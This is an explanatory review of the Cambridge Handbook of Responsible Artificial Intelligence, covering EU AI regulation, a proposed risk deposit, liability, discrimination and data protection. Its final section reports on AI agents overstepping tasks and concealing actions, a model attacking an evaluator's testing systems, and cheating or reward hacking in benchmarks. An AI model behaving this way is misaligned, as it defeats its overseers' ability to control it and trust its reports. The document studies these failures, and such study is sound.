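# The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence (2022)

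## What is the handbook, and how have scholars received it?

*The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of 28 chapters on the ethics, law and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Cambridge University Press published it online on 28 October 2022 and in print the same year. It is free to read and share under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and prohibits commercial use and altered versions.

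Four researchers with ties to the University of Freiburg in Germany edited the book. Silja Voeneky is a professor of public international law and a former member of the German Ethics Council. Philipp Kellmeyer is a neurologist who studies brain–computer interfaces, Oliver Mueller is a philosopher of technology, and Wolfram Burgard is a roboticist who had moved to Nuremberg by the time of publication. Each editor also wrote or co-wrote a chapter. Legal scholars contributed to 16 of the 28 chapters and philosophers wrote another eight, so the book covers statutes and principles far more than how AI systems work.

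### From a virtual conference to a book

In *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues credit the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS), which supported their research group on responsible AI from 2018 to 2021. In June 2020 the group held a virtual conference, "Global Perspectives on Responsible AI", with scholars from Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States. According to *Book Launch* (FRIAS, 2022), conference participants wrote all 28 chapters, but the editors say only that "many chapters" have strong links to the conference. Several chapters discuss a European Commission proposal from April 2021, so much of the writing came after the conference.

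That proposal was the draft AI Act, the first version of the European Union's law on AI. The Commission sorted uses of AI by risk. It wanted to ban a few, such as social scoring by public authorities. Its "high-risk" group covered listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, along with AI used as a safety component in products already under EU safety law. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep technical records, provide for human oversight and show that they met the rules before going to market. The Commission proposed little more for chatbots and deepfakes than a duty to tell people what they were dealing with, and no new duties for most other software.

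When the handbook appeared, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet settled their positions on the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The version they adopted in 2024 added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the handbook went online. Two days later, the University of Freiburg, in *Publication of the Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), promised readers a discussion of AI's governance challenges "for the next decade".

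### What the eight parts cover

Part I covers the foundations. Burgard surveys machine learning and robotics, and the other authors ask what AI agents are, whom they should serve and whether they can take moral considerations into account. Part II covers governance and is the largest part, with six chapters. Thomas Burri, an international lawyer, traces the draft AI Act to non-binding ethics frameworks, whose norms passed into European law without going through international law. Jonathan Zittrain warns of "intellectual debt", which builds up when a society relies on systems that work although nobody can explain why.

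In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, Risse borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's distinction between technologies like nuclear power and more flexible ones like roads. Nuclear power requires an industrial, scientific and military elite wherever a country adopts it, while planners can use roads to connect people or to cut some of them off from work. Risse considers AI flexible too, and argues that it can strengthen democracy if people design it for that purpose. His main proposal is a "digital public infrastructure", akin to parks and libraries for the internet, run by community institutions or publicly funded non-profit bodies. He says less about how states would take control of this space from the companies that hold it now. He also discusses general AI, meaning AI that approximates human performance across many domains. He wrote that engineers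 were "nowhere near" a system smarter than people, but added that a few breakthroughs might speed things up enormously, a caveat that has held up better than the estimate. The *Handbook on Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later devoted 34 chapters by 59 authors to the theme of AI and democracy.

Weixing Shen and Yun Liu describe China's AI rules in 2021, when the country had no unified AI law. They gather these rules from statutes on data security, personal information and e-commerce, and from a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms. They predicted that China would probably enact a similar law soon after the EU passed its AI Act, but so far it has not. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also saw China laying the groundwork for a "capstone" national law, after binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and generative AI. Yet Legal 500's *Topics and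 Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* still lists general statutes and administrative measures rather than a dedicated AI law, and Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, presents quick, targeted rules as China's preferred method. Shen and Liu correctly expected China to move from voluntary principles to binding rules, but those rules have not taken the form they predicted.

Part III deals with liability, Part IV with discrimination and Part V with data protection. Part V ends with a case study of South Korea during the COVID-19 pandemic, by Sangchul Park, Yong Lim and Haksoo Ko. The South Korean government relied on AI-based contact tracing instead of strict lockdowns. The biggest obstacle was the country's stringent data-protection rules. Officials overcame it by using a separate legal framework from 2015, which gave agencies wide authority to process personal data for epidemiological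 purposes.

Part VI covers companies. Jan Lieder asks whether an algorithm could sit on a company's board. In 2014 newspapers reported that a Hong Kong investment firm had appointed one, though it turned out to have only observer status. German law reserves board seats for natural persons, and Lieder would keep that rule because an algorithm cannot answer personally for its decisions. He wants boards to report on their AI strategy and ethical guidelines instead. Strine (2025), writing on American corporations after the EU had adopted its AI Act, treats such internal governance as a separate policy field from outside regulation and stresses that outside regulation remains important.

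In the chapter on cartels, *Autonomization and Antitrust*, Thomas (2022) examines how competition law applies to pricing software that learns by trial and error. The law forbids firms to agree on prices but tolerates "tacit" collusion, in which each firm watches its rivals and adapts. European courts distinguish the two by asking whether firms "knowingly" replaced competition with cooperation. Thomas points out that this test may fail for learning software, because such programs might settle on a high common price without any human knowing. Researchers disagreed about how likely that was, though one study he cites found that learning algorithms can collude on their own.

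Thomas proposes judging the signals that firms or their algorithms send, such as price announcements. A signal would be unlawful if it left consumers worse off than they would be in the same market without it. He rejects two more obvious solutions. Asking whether the algorithm itself acted "knowingly" would make the word meaningless. Firms could not obey a ban on every collusive outcome, because a firm that cannot tell whether collusion would produce a price of €4 or €5 cannot tell whether charging €4 is legal. Thomas's test gives firms a clear choice, to send the signal or not, but requires courts to make a difficult economic comparison.

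Regulators and lawmakers have since responded to the problem he identified. Inderst and Thomas (2025), in *Algorithms and Antitrust*, report that the European Commission and the British competition authority now recognise algorithmic collusion in their guidelines, and that Germany and Italy have passed special provisions. Scholars disagree on whether the older law suffices. The chapter *Artificial intelligence and competition law*, in a later Cambridge handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, warns that autonomous collusion may fall outside EU law. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that antitrust law can apply to it.

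In the chapter on finance, Matthias Paul responds to scholars who argue that AI creates new risks in data quality, cybersecurity, financial stability and ethics. He argues that all four risks predate AI and that AI can reduce some of them, for example by detecting attacks. This shows that the risks are not new, but regulators have more reason to care whether they have grown. Paul still wants the field regulated and considers the draft AI Act's risk-based approach suitable.

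Part VII covers medicine and the brain. In *Medical AI*, Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke (2022) follow a course of treatment from the first consultation to aftercare and find gaps in the international guidance at each stage. For instance, the guidance leaves unclear whether a doctor must independently review the data from a patient's wearable device or may only check that it is plausible, and how much the patient must be told about the AI involved. They want the World Medical Association, an international body of physicians, to fill these gaps because national rules of medical conduct already draw on its declarations. Christoph Krönke examines "AI alter egos", systems that gather a person's health data and propose diagnoses, and judges existing EU law adequate for them.

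Kellmeyer discusses "neurorights", proposed protections for mental privacy and mental integrity against technology that reads or alters brain activity. He thinks existing human rights cover both, but that people need ways to enforce them in court. Boris Essmann and Mueller add "cyberbilities", capabilities that arise when a person and a machine act together, as with a brain–computer interface. The last part, Part VIII, covers national security and armed conflict.

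These chapters disagree about whether existing law is adequate, and the editors do not resolve the disagreement. Krönke and Kellmeyer think existing law is mostly sufficient, and Ebrahim Afsah takes a similar view on national security. Thomas and the contributors on liability and product regulation see gaps that call for a new reading of the law or new rules.

### What the editors mean by responsible AI

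The editors give no single definition of "responsible AI". *Introduction* (2022), by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, presents the book as a basis for working out "what could become relevant features of Responsible AI". They come closest to a standard in the last paragraph, where they write that responsible governance should further scientific progress and the stability and flourishing of individuals and of humanity. This is too general to determine whether a particular product, such as face-recognition software, qualifies as responsible.

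The contributors understand responsible AI in different ways. For Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo, it means a system that has no goals of its own and that people supervise closely. Catrin Misselhorn focuses on whether a machine can recognise morally relevant factors and act on them. Dustin Lewis, writing about war, places responsibility with people, who must be able to understand and assess any AI they use and attribute its effects to someone. In the Chinese chapter, the term covers a system of norms ranging from voluntary principles to binding law.

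One system could pass some of these tests and fail others. A care robot that weighs a patient's independence against her safety has the kind of moral ability that interests Misselhorn, but it fails a test like Lewis's if nobody can reconstruct why it chose as it did. The handbook therefore offers several possible meanings of "responsible AI", and readers who cite it for the term need to say whose they mean.

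Loose definitions are common in the field. BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a later survey of British work, includes among its seven lessons that the "AI" in responsible AI is an elusive and fast-moving target, and that responsible AI is an ecosystem to look after rather than a problem to solve. On that view, a fixed definition from 2022 would have dated quickly, though a provisional one would still have given the contributors a shared subject to disagree about.

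### Reviews and citations

The fullest independent assessment is Franklin's (2023) book review, *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, in the journal *Prometheus*. Franklin supplies a framework from the philosopher Nicole Vincent, who separates six senses of "responsible". A person may be responsible by having a good character (virtue), having duties that come with a position (role), deserving blame for a result (outcome), having caused it (causal), or having the mental abilities that make it fair to hold them to account (capacity). Responsibility can also mean what a person must do or undergo to set things right (liability). Franklin acknowledges that the book does not use these categories explicitly.

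He finds that liability gets more attention than any other sense of responsibility, but his own sorting of the chapters does not support this. He discusses 16 of the 28 chapters and places three each under liability, role, outcome, causal and capacity responsibility, and one under virtue. He does not discuss Jan von Hein's chapter, which is half of the book's part on liability, or any of the three chapters on data governance.

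Thomas Metzinger's chapter is a poor fit among the three that Franklin places under liability. Metzinger proposes a global charter for AI, and Franklin reads his call for worldwide safety standards as a call for consensus on liability. But according to the editors' summary, Metzinger asks for safety standards, early steps against an arms race and a halt to any attempt at artificial consciousness. These measures are meant to prevent harm and don't settle who must make amends once it has occurred. Role responsibility would have been a better heading, since Metzinger tells researchers and governments what their duties are. Franklin also leaves out the argument about artificial consciousness, which has no obvious place in a scheme for assigning responsibility.

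Franklin also makes a mistake in his account of Johanna Thoma's chapter. She contrasts AI acting for individuals, who are usually not neutral about risk, with AI acting for designers or regulators, who have reason to be. Franklin attributes risk neutrality to both sides of this contrast. His taxonomy is still useful for separating the different questions grouped under the word "responsible", but it is an unreliable guide to what particular authors argue.

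Franklin calls *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) comprehensive, timely and "indispensable". He disputes none of its arguments, though he wonders whether existing norms are enough for national security, as Afsah believes. Cambridge University Press quotes his praise on its page for the book, where it cites no other review.

Other praise carries less weight. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price recommends *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* as essential reading on its back cover. Publishers solicit such endorsements, and Price had co-founded a research centre on existential risk with Tallinn, one of the contributors. ODBMS.org's listing of the handbook (2026) calls it a "landmark" volume that is "widely adopted and cited", but gives no figures. The publisher's page shows 12 citations, though this count may miss works that cite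 a single chapter.

The handbook has received little recorded attention for a free book from a major press on a subject of such wide interest. Law journals may hold reviews that the publisher does not quote, but no work of law or governance from 2023 to 2026 is known to discuss the handbook as a whole. Some contributors have continued their arguments elsewhere. Thomas developed his with the economist Roman Inderst, and Risse reused his chapter's title for a chapter in his later book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* (2023).

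## How should the law handle dangerous products, discrimination and personal data?

Thorsten Schmidt, a mathematician, and Silja Voeneky, one of the book's editors, make the handbook's most detailed proposal for regulation. They want companies to deposit money against future damage before selling a high-risk AI product. They define a product or service as high-risk if it could do major damage to people's lives or health, or to common goods such as the environment or a country's financial stability.

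### A deposit before market entry

In *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (2021), a German version of their chapter, Schmidt and Vöneky argue that the two usual ways of controlling dangerous products are inadequate even in combination. One is to check products before they go on sale, but companies can evade these checks, as carmakers did by cheating on diesel emissions tests. The other is to let victims sue afterwards. A company may weigh the distant risk of a lawsuit against large immediate profits, and it can limit what it pays by settling or going bankrupt. They cite the opioid crisis in the United States as a failure of this kind.

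The Future of Life Institute has more faith in lawsuits. Its *FLI position on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence*, a response to a later EU proposal, argues that liability encourages companies to reduce risks before they release a product. That is plausible for companies that could afford to lose the case, but Schmidt and Voeneky worry most about those that could not.

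They also find weaknesses in the rules for particular products. EU law requires less testing for brain-stimulation devices than for new drugs. Germany's road traffic law, as amended in 2017, allows drivers to use automated driving functions for their "intended purpose" but lets the manufacturer define that purpose.

Under the proposed scheme, the law would first list the kinds of AI product that look high-risk. A commission of independent experts would examine each such product, using test cases and data on similar products. If the commission confirmed the risk, it would write scenarios, each with a possible loss and a likelihood. It would use these scenarios and the company's finances to set the "regulatory capital", the sum that the company must pay into a fund before the product enters the market. The company would also need a way to test the product against a benchmark from the commission.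 The German version adds that an AI driver should be at least as good as a human one.

Once the product was on sale, the company would have to collect data on its performance. The commission would review the case regularly, possibly every year, and could raise or lower the deposit. If the product caused damage, the fund would pay victims from that company's deposit, and the company would owe anything the deposit didn't cover. If it caused none for perhaps 5 to 10 years, the company would get its deposit back.

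The authors expect the objection that start-ups could not afford a deposit. They reply that investors already finance young companies through years of losses, and that a refundable payment should deter investors no more than a permit procedure does. A government could also support a product it considered valuable, as Germany did when it bought a stake in the vaccine maker CureVac. The authors also expect to be accused of over-regulation, and they answer that lawmakers should list only the most obvious dangers and that the refund keeps the burden on safe products low.

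Schmidt and Vöneky reject compulsory insurance because insurers may refuse to cover new products that have little data, and would charge for it if they agreed. Germany's genetic engineering law provided for compulsory insurance, but the government never issued the necessary regulation. The lack of data is also a problem for their own scheme, since the expert commission would need the same loss estimates that insurers lack. They mention mathematical tools for extreme events and for cases in which nobody can assign a probability, but do not use them to calculate a deposit.

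### Why a company might choose the more dangerous product

The case for a deposit rests on a simple model. A company must choose between two AI products, and the riskier one earns more if all goes well. If things go badly, either product causes losses large enough to bankrupt the company, but the riskier one causes far more damage. The owners lose the company in either case, so they compare only what the products earn if all goes well. They choose the riskier product however large the damage might be.

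Suppose a company invests 100 in one of two products, each with a 99% chance of success. The safer product gains 10% if it succeeds and loses 120% if it fails. The riskier one gains 20% or loses 2,000%.

| | Safer product | Riskier product |
|---|---|---|
| Company's wealth after success | 110 | 120 |
| Company's wealth after failure, before bankruptcy protection | −20 | −1,900 |
| Expected wealth, with losses capped at zero | 108.9 | 118.8 |
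| Expected loss left to others | 0.2 | 19 |

The company prefers the riskier product, which is worth 118.8 to it, over the safer one, which is worth 108.9. Society as a whole also bears the uncovered losses, so the safer product is worth 108.7 to society and the riskier one only 99.8.

To correct the company's choice, Schmidt and Voeneky borrow a formula from a 2017 paper on banking risk by Viral Acharya and colleagues:

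regulatory capital = (g / c) × P × ES

Here P is the probability of bankruptcy, ES (the expected shortfall) is the average uncovered loss when bankruptcy happens, g is the cost to the public of each unit of uncovered loss, and c is the value to the company of a unit of money today. The handbook's definition of ES already includes P, so its printed formula would count P twice. With g and c both set to 1, the company would pay 0.2 for the safer product (1% of 20) and 19 for the riskier one (1% of 1,900). After these payments, the safer product is also better for the company, by 108.7 to 99.8.

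This works if the company never gets the money back, as in the model, which subtracts the payment from the company's wealth at the start. In the actual proposal, the company gets a refund unless the product causes damage, so its real cost is mainly losing the use of the money in the meantime. Suppose the fund holds the deposit for ten years and pays no interest. If the company could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a deposit of 19 costs it about 7.5 in today's money, including the 1% chance of losing the deposit. That is less than the 9.9 it expects to gain from the riskier product, so it still chooses that product. At 10% a year, the cost rises to about 11.7 and the company switches. A refundable deposit might therefore deter a start-up that borrows at high rates but not a rich technology company.

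The deposit also gives victims little compensation. If the riskier product fails, their uncovered loss is 1,900, but the fund holds only 19. The company owes the other 1,881, but it is bankrupt. A deposit that covered the whole loss would be 19 times the original investment, and few companies could pay it. Schmidt and Voeneky nevertheless say that the deposits would ensure compensation for all damage.

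Pooling would help with this. A hundred companies with independent risks of this size would deposit a total of 1,900, enough for one disaster, but the fund could not then repay the other 99 companies in full. The authors prefer to keep each company's money separate, and say that if the whole fund were liable, the state would have to guarantee the refunds. Taxpayers would then bear the loss again, which the scheme was supposed to prevent. A non-refundable charge would match the model better and could build up a common reserve, but it would remove the refunds that make the plan attractive to start-ups.

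The commission's experts will often disagree about the risk. The proposal is to combine their estimates, giving more weight to experts whose past estimates varied less. If one expert's estimates have a variance of 1 and another's a variance of 3, the first gets three-quarters of the weight. If the first suggests a deposit of 19 and the second 57, the combined deposit would be 28.5. This makes sense for frequent events such as minor car accidents. But for a disaster with a 1% chance, an expert could be consistently wrong for decades before anyone had the data to notice.

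### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

Schmidt and Voeneky meant their scheme to supplement the draft AI Act. They criticized the draft for having no permit procedure and no relevant liability rules. Companies could check their own compliance for most of the uses the draft listed.

Thomas Burri's chapter traces the draft AI Act to voluntary ethics frameworks. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for trustworthy AI, which included human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and good data governance. The draft, published two years later, would have made all four binding on high-risk systems. The guidelines also asked developers to consider society and the environment, but the draft only encouraged voluntary codes on these matters. The AI Act of 2024 refers to the guidelines in its preamble, which supports Burri's account.

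His point that the norms bypassed international law fits the order of events. No treaty on AI existed in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened one for signature in September 2024, after the EU had passed its own law.

The final AI Act kept self-assessment for most listed uses and does not require a deposit. But it includes something like the monitoring in Schmidt and Voeneky's scheme, since companies must track how high-risk systems perform after sale and report serious incidents. According to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), the Act's tools for helping regulators learn also include real-world testing and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under an authority's supervision. These tools produce evidence about risk, but the Act has no deposit to adjust in response.

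General-purpose models would make such a deposit hard to set. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, describes how ChatGPT disrupted the draft AI Act, which sorted systems by their intended purpose. One model can help with a medical diagnosis, write a story and produce software, so it belongs in several risk classes at once. Lawmakers added rules for such models based on capability instead, and Schrepel argues that they had time to do so only because the Act had not yet passed. An expert commission setting the deposit would face the same difficulty. It could try to anticipate losses from every use of a model, or charge each application separately and leave the model's developer paying nothing. It could, however, revise its decision at the next yearly review without waiting for a new law.

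The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

### Who pays for physical harm, and who pays for unfair treatment?

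Prevention will sometimes fail, and someone then has to pay for the harm. Christiane Wendehorst, who helped write a 2019 report on liability for AI for the European Commission, divides the dangers of AI into two kinds. Safety risks include death, injury and damage to property, and she would add loss of data. Fundamental rights risks include discrimination, manipulation and surveillance. The line between the two is sometimes unclear. Diagnosed depression counts as an injury, while stress without a diagnosis is closer to a harm to rights.

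The division matters because most liability law deals with physical harm. AI makes even those cases hard to prove. If a smart watering system floods a house, the cause might be the system itself, a humidity sensor from another company or faulty weather data. If the system uses machine learning, nobody can fully predict or explain the software's behaviour. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, which cites Wendehorst's chapter, notes that the law already copes with complex industries such as energy and pharmaceuticals, but considers AI's combination of opacity, complexity and autonomy new.

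Wendehorst favours strict liability for devices that are physically very dangerous. Under strict liability, the person responsible pays even if nobody was at fault and the device had no defect. She would apply it to large cleaning robots in public places, but not to small robot vacuum cleaners, because millions of owners would need insurance against accidents that hardly ever happen. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems is therefore too broad for deciding where strict liability should apply. She adds that the same rule should cover delivery vehicles driven by humans and by AI, because the difference doesn't matter to a person who is run over.

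Wendehorst's most useful idea for harms to rights is to treat AI like an employee. If a bank clerk miscalculates a customer's credit score, the bank may be liable. If software makes the same mistake, the bank may avoid liability by showing that it bought a reputable product and monitored it properly. Wendehorst would hold the bank to the same standard in both cases. The customer would not have to prove that the software was defective, but this approach helps only where the bank already owed the customer a duty to get the score right.

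In 2020 the European Parliament proposed its own liability law, with strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI and a presumption of fault for the operators of other systems. The proposal also covered "significant immaterial harm" that led to a financial loss. Wendehorst objects that this had no sensible limit. If high-risk hiring software correctly advised an employer against a candidate, the operator could still owe the candidate the lost income.

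Jan von Hein criticises the Parliament's plan for its rules on which country's law applies. The EU's existing regulation, Rome II, normally applies the law of the place where the injury happened, but two people who live in the same country can rely on that country's law, and the parties may choose a law themselves. The Parliament's text dropped these exceptions. Suppose a German resident's low-risk robot injures another German resident in Italy. Under Rome II, German law would govern the whole claim. Under the proposal, a new EU rule would determine whether the owner was liable, and Italian law would determine the amount of compensation and the deadline for suing.

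Von Hein calls the plan a regrettable step backwards. His criticism is strongest for lower-risk systems, where national laws would still have mattered. For high-risk systems, the plan would have created one set of rules for the whole EU, which would have made the choice between German and Italian law much less important. But it would not have covered injuries outside the EU. If a system in Freiburg caused damage in Basel, the Swiss victim would have had to rely on Rome II.

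The Parliament's plan did not become law. *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* reports that the Commission instead proposed two directives in September 2022, an AI Liability Directive and a new Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that someone's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

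The new Product Liability Directive passed in 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers defects that arise through updates or learning while the manufacturer still controls the product. When technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume there was one if the victim shows that it is likely. Wendehorst wanted to go further, so that victims of harm specific to AI would not have to prove a defect at all. Still, the directive fixes much of what she criticised in the law on safety risks.

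The directive does much less about her other category. It covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, but according to its preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under it. Arenos Karsten (2025), in *Closing the Gap*, finds that the EU's AI rules concentrate on prevention and offer victims little or no compensation. This criticism is too harsh for physical injuries under the new directive, but fairer for harms to rights. Even there, older laws give victims some options. A woman rejected for a job by biased software can seek compensation from the employer under EU anti-discrimination law, but she has no comparable claim against the software's developer under the new directive.

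### Can an accurate prediction still be unfair?

Anti-discrimination law also raises the question of which predictions are unfair. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch examines statistical profiling, which predicts what a person will do from the behaviour of a group they belong to. According to Voeneky and colleagues, he thinks computers may do this more fairly than people, since they need not rely on stereotypes or the few cases one person has seen.

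Hinsch holds that a statistical profile can be accurate and still unjust. Suppose 10% of borrowers in one district fail to repay their loans, against 4% elsewhere. A bank that refuses everyone in the district relies on a correct statistic, but it turns away 90 people who would have repaid for every 10 who would not. Hinsch regards discrimination as a social practice that follows rules and imposes unreasonable burdens on particular people, so on his view the bank's policy could be unjust. He proposes a fairness index to judge whether a profile is procedurally fair. Such an index could help regulators compare profiles, but someone would still have to decide how large a burden is reasonable.

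Antje von Ungern-Sternberg argues that anti-discrimination law already contains a "right to reasonable inferences", which protects people from poorly founded conclusions about them. Other scholars had called for this as a new right. A company that treats protected groups differently, or whose system puts them at a disadvantage, has to justify this, and it can hardly do so with a bad statistical method. But she acknowledges that nobody had yet settled what counts as a good method.

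Her argument works best for characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin and disability. EU anti-discrimination law does not protect every group that an algorithm might identify. If a lender charged people more because they shop late at night, those customers would have a claim only if the practice also disadvantaged a protected group.

Other laws now fill part of this gap. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Data protection law restricts such decisions. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias, and allows them to use sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The delay in technical standards shows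 that the law can still require a sound method before experts have agreed on what one is, a problem von Ungern-Sternberg identified.

### Should AI have its own data protection rules?

Checking an AI system for bias often requires personal data, and so does training it. Two chapters argue that European data protection law suits AI badly, and Ralf Poscher's is the more radical. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so any use of such data needs a justification. Poscher would give up this independent right, a position he calls a "no-right thesis", and instead ask whether a particular use threatens other rights, such as liberty or equality.

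For example, a hospital might train software on old X-rays to detect tumours. Under Poscher's approach, the training alone would not interfere with a fundamental right. It would have to endanger something else, for instance because an insurer could use the software to turn away sick people. This approach would direct attention to real harm, but it would make early protection harder, since people often cannot know how someone will use their data later, and by the time they can show discrimination, it has already happened. Poscher's thesis also conflicts with the wording of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which lists data protection as a separate right.

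Boris Paal focuses on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires companies to collect data for a specific purpose and to use no more than they need, but developers of machine learning often want large amounts of data and may find new uses for it later. Paal therefore suggests that lawmakers consider a separate legal basis for processing data with AI.

Regulators have since interpreted existing law as allowing more than Paal's diagnosis suggests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted that companies may be able to train AI models on the basis of a "legitimate interest". They must show that they need the data and that people's rights do not outweigh this interest. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that this basis can cover developing and operating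 AI. That would give companies some of the certainty Paal wanted without the separate regime he suggested. Poscher's idea has had less success, since the Charter still protects personal data as a separate right.

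## Whom should an AI agent serve, and who can supervise it?

Liability law can make a company pay for what its AI does, but the company still has to know how to make the AI behave properly. In the handbook's second chapter, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, address this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks flexibly, as humans do.

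### A delegate with no goals of its own

Tallinn and Ngo describe three ways people might use such AI. As a tool, it would work like ordinary software, with an interface designed for each task. They think this would be too limiting for AGI, because nobody can design an interface for every possible request, and because a job like running a company involves many decisions the owner never sees. A fully autonomous AI would pursue its own goals indefinitely, and humans might have no veto. It would have an incentive to steer people's decisions towards those goals. Companies or states might build one anyway, because it could act faster than its rivals by not waiting for human approval.

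Tallinn and Ngo prefer a delegate AI, which carries out tasks on request and has no lasting goals beyond them. It can work out what a person wants and make decisions without checking each one with them, but it acts only once someone gives it a task.

They take their definition of alignment from the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI aligned with a human if it is trying to do what that human wants it to do. An aligned AI can still misunderstand a request or fail at it. They add that a delegate must try to do *only* what the person intends, within the tasks she has set. Context matters as well as her exact words. For example, someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon probably doesn't want three changes and an overnight layover.

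The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours AI that serves everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Tallinn and Ngo object that such a system might conclude that it understands people's interests better than they do, and then hide information or disobey. They propose a "principle of deference", under which designers should be wary of AI that acts when its user has explicitly told it not to. An AI that follows this principle could still refuse an order to do something illegal.

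This makes a delegate less useful. While booking the flight, it would not cancel a gym membership its user had forgotten, no matter how much money that would save, and it would not stop her from making a series of bad decisions. Tallinn and Ngo accept this because it is easier to train an agent to respect a clear boundary, and because such a boundary might prevent agents from gradually becoming fully autonomous.

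Most AI agents now resemble delegates, carrying out tasks that users set, but they do not always stay within those tasks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something or avoid detection.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) describes a hacking exercise that a configuration error had made impossible. The model the institute was testing ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's own testing systems. It was misaligned by Tallinn and Ngo's definition, because nobody intended it to attack those systems. But their remedy addresses long-term goals, and the model was apparently still pursuing the short-term goal of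 completing the exercise, so the remedy would not have prevented this.

### Bad rewards and wrong goals

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out and receives a reward for good results. Tallinn and Ngo see two ways for this to go wrong. The first, the problem of outer alignment, is that the developer may specify the reward badly, so that it encourages the wrong behaviour. The model may then settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward, which NIST, the American standards agency, calls by its common name, "reward hacking".

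Tallinn and Ngo expected such loopholes to become harder to close as training environments grew more complex. Agents still exploit them. All the models AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists the worst results as 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

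Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter more. Even so, an agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs would cheat about eight times in every thousand tasks.

Inner alignment is harder to test. Even with a correct reward, a system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. Tallinn and Ngo imagine a virtual environment full of traps, where an AI is rewarded each time it follows an instruction. Getting trapped would stop it from finishing its task, so it learns to avoid traps. It may have learned to value survival as a means of following instructions, or for its own sake. Both versions behave alike and earn nearly the same reward, so training does not reliably produce the right one.

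The developer could separate obedience from survival by sometimes telling the AI to walk into a trap and rewarding it for obeying. That works because the developer has already thought of survival as a possible false goal. Tallinn and Ngo expect training for general tasks to create many incentives toward false goals that nobody has anticipated.

InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This fits the worry about inner alignment, since the models had learned something broader than the trick that earned the reward. Test results like Gray Swan's cannot show whether an agent cheats out of a habit that training rewarded directly or as part of a wider goal.

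### Users as supervisors

Correcting unwanted goals takes a great deal of feedback. Training an AI to play a difficult game well can take billions of steps, and developers cannot watch a general system in every setting where people use it. Tallinn and Ngo therefore want users to help supervise it. Users would report when an AI misunderstood them, contradicted itself or acted without instructions, and developers would use these reports to train later versions. Developers could even penalise helpful actions that went beyond the task. Users would find it easier to report these problems than to judge an action's long-term consequences.

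Users do notice when AI agents overreach. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people who post about software are not typical users. Hidden cheating may also be rare in these posts because users seldom detect it.

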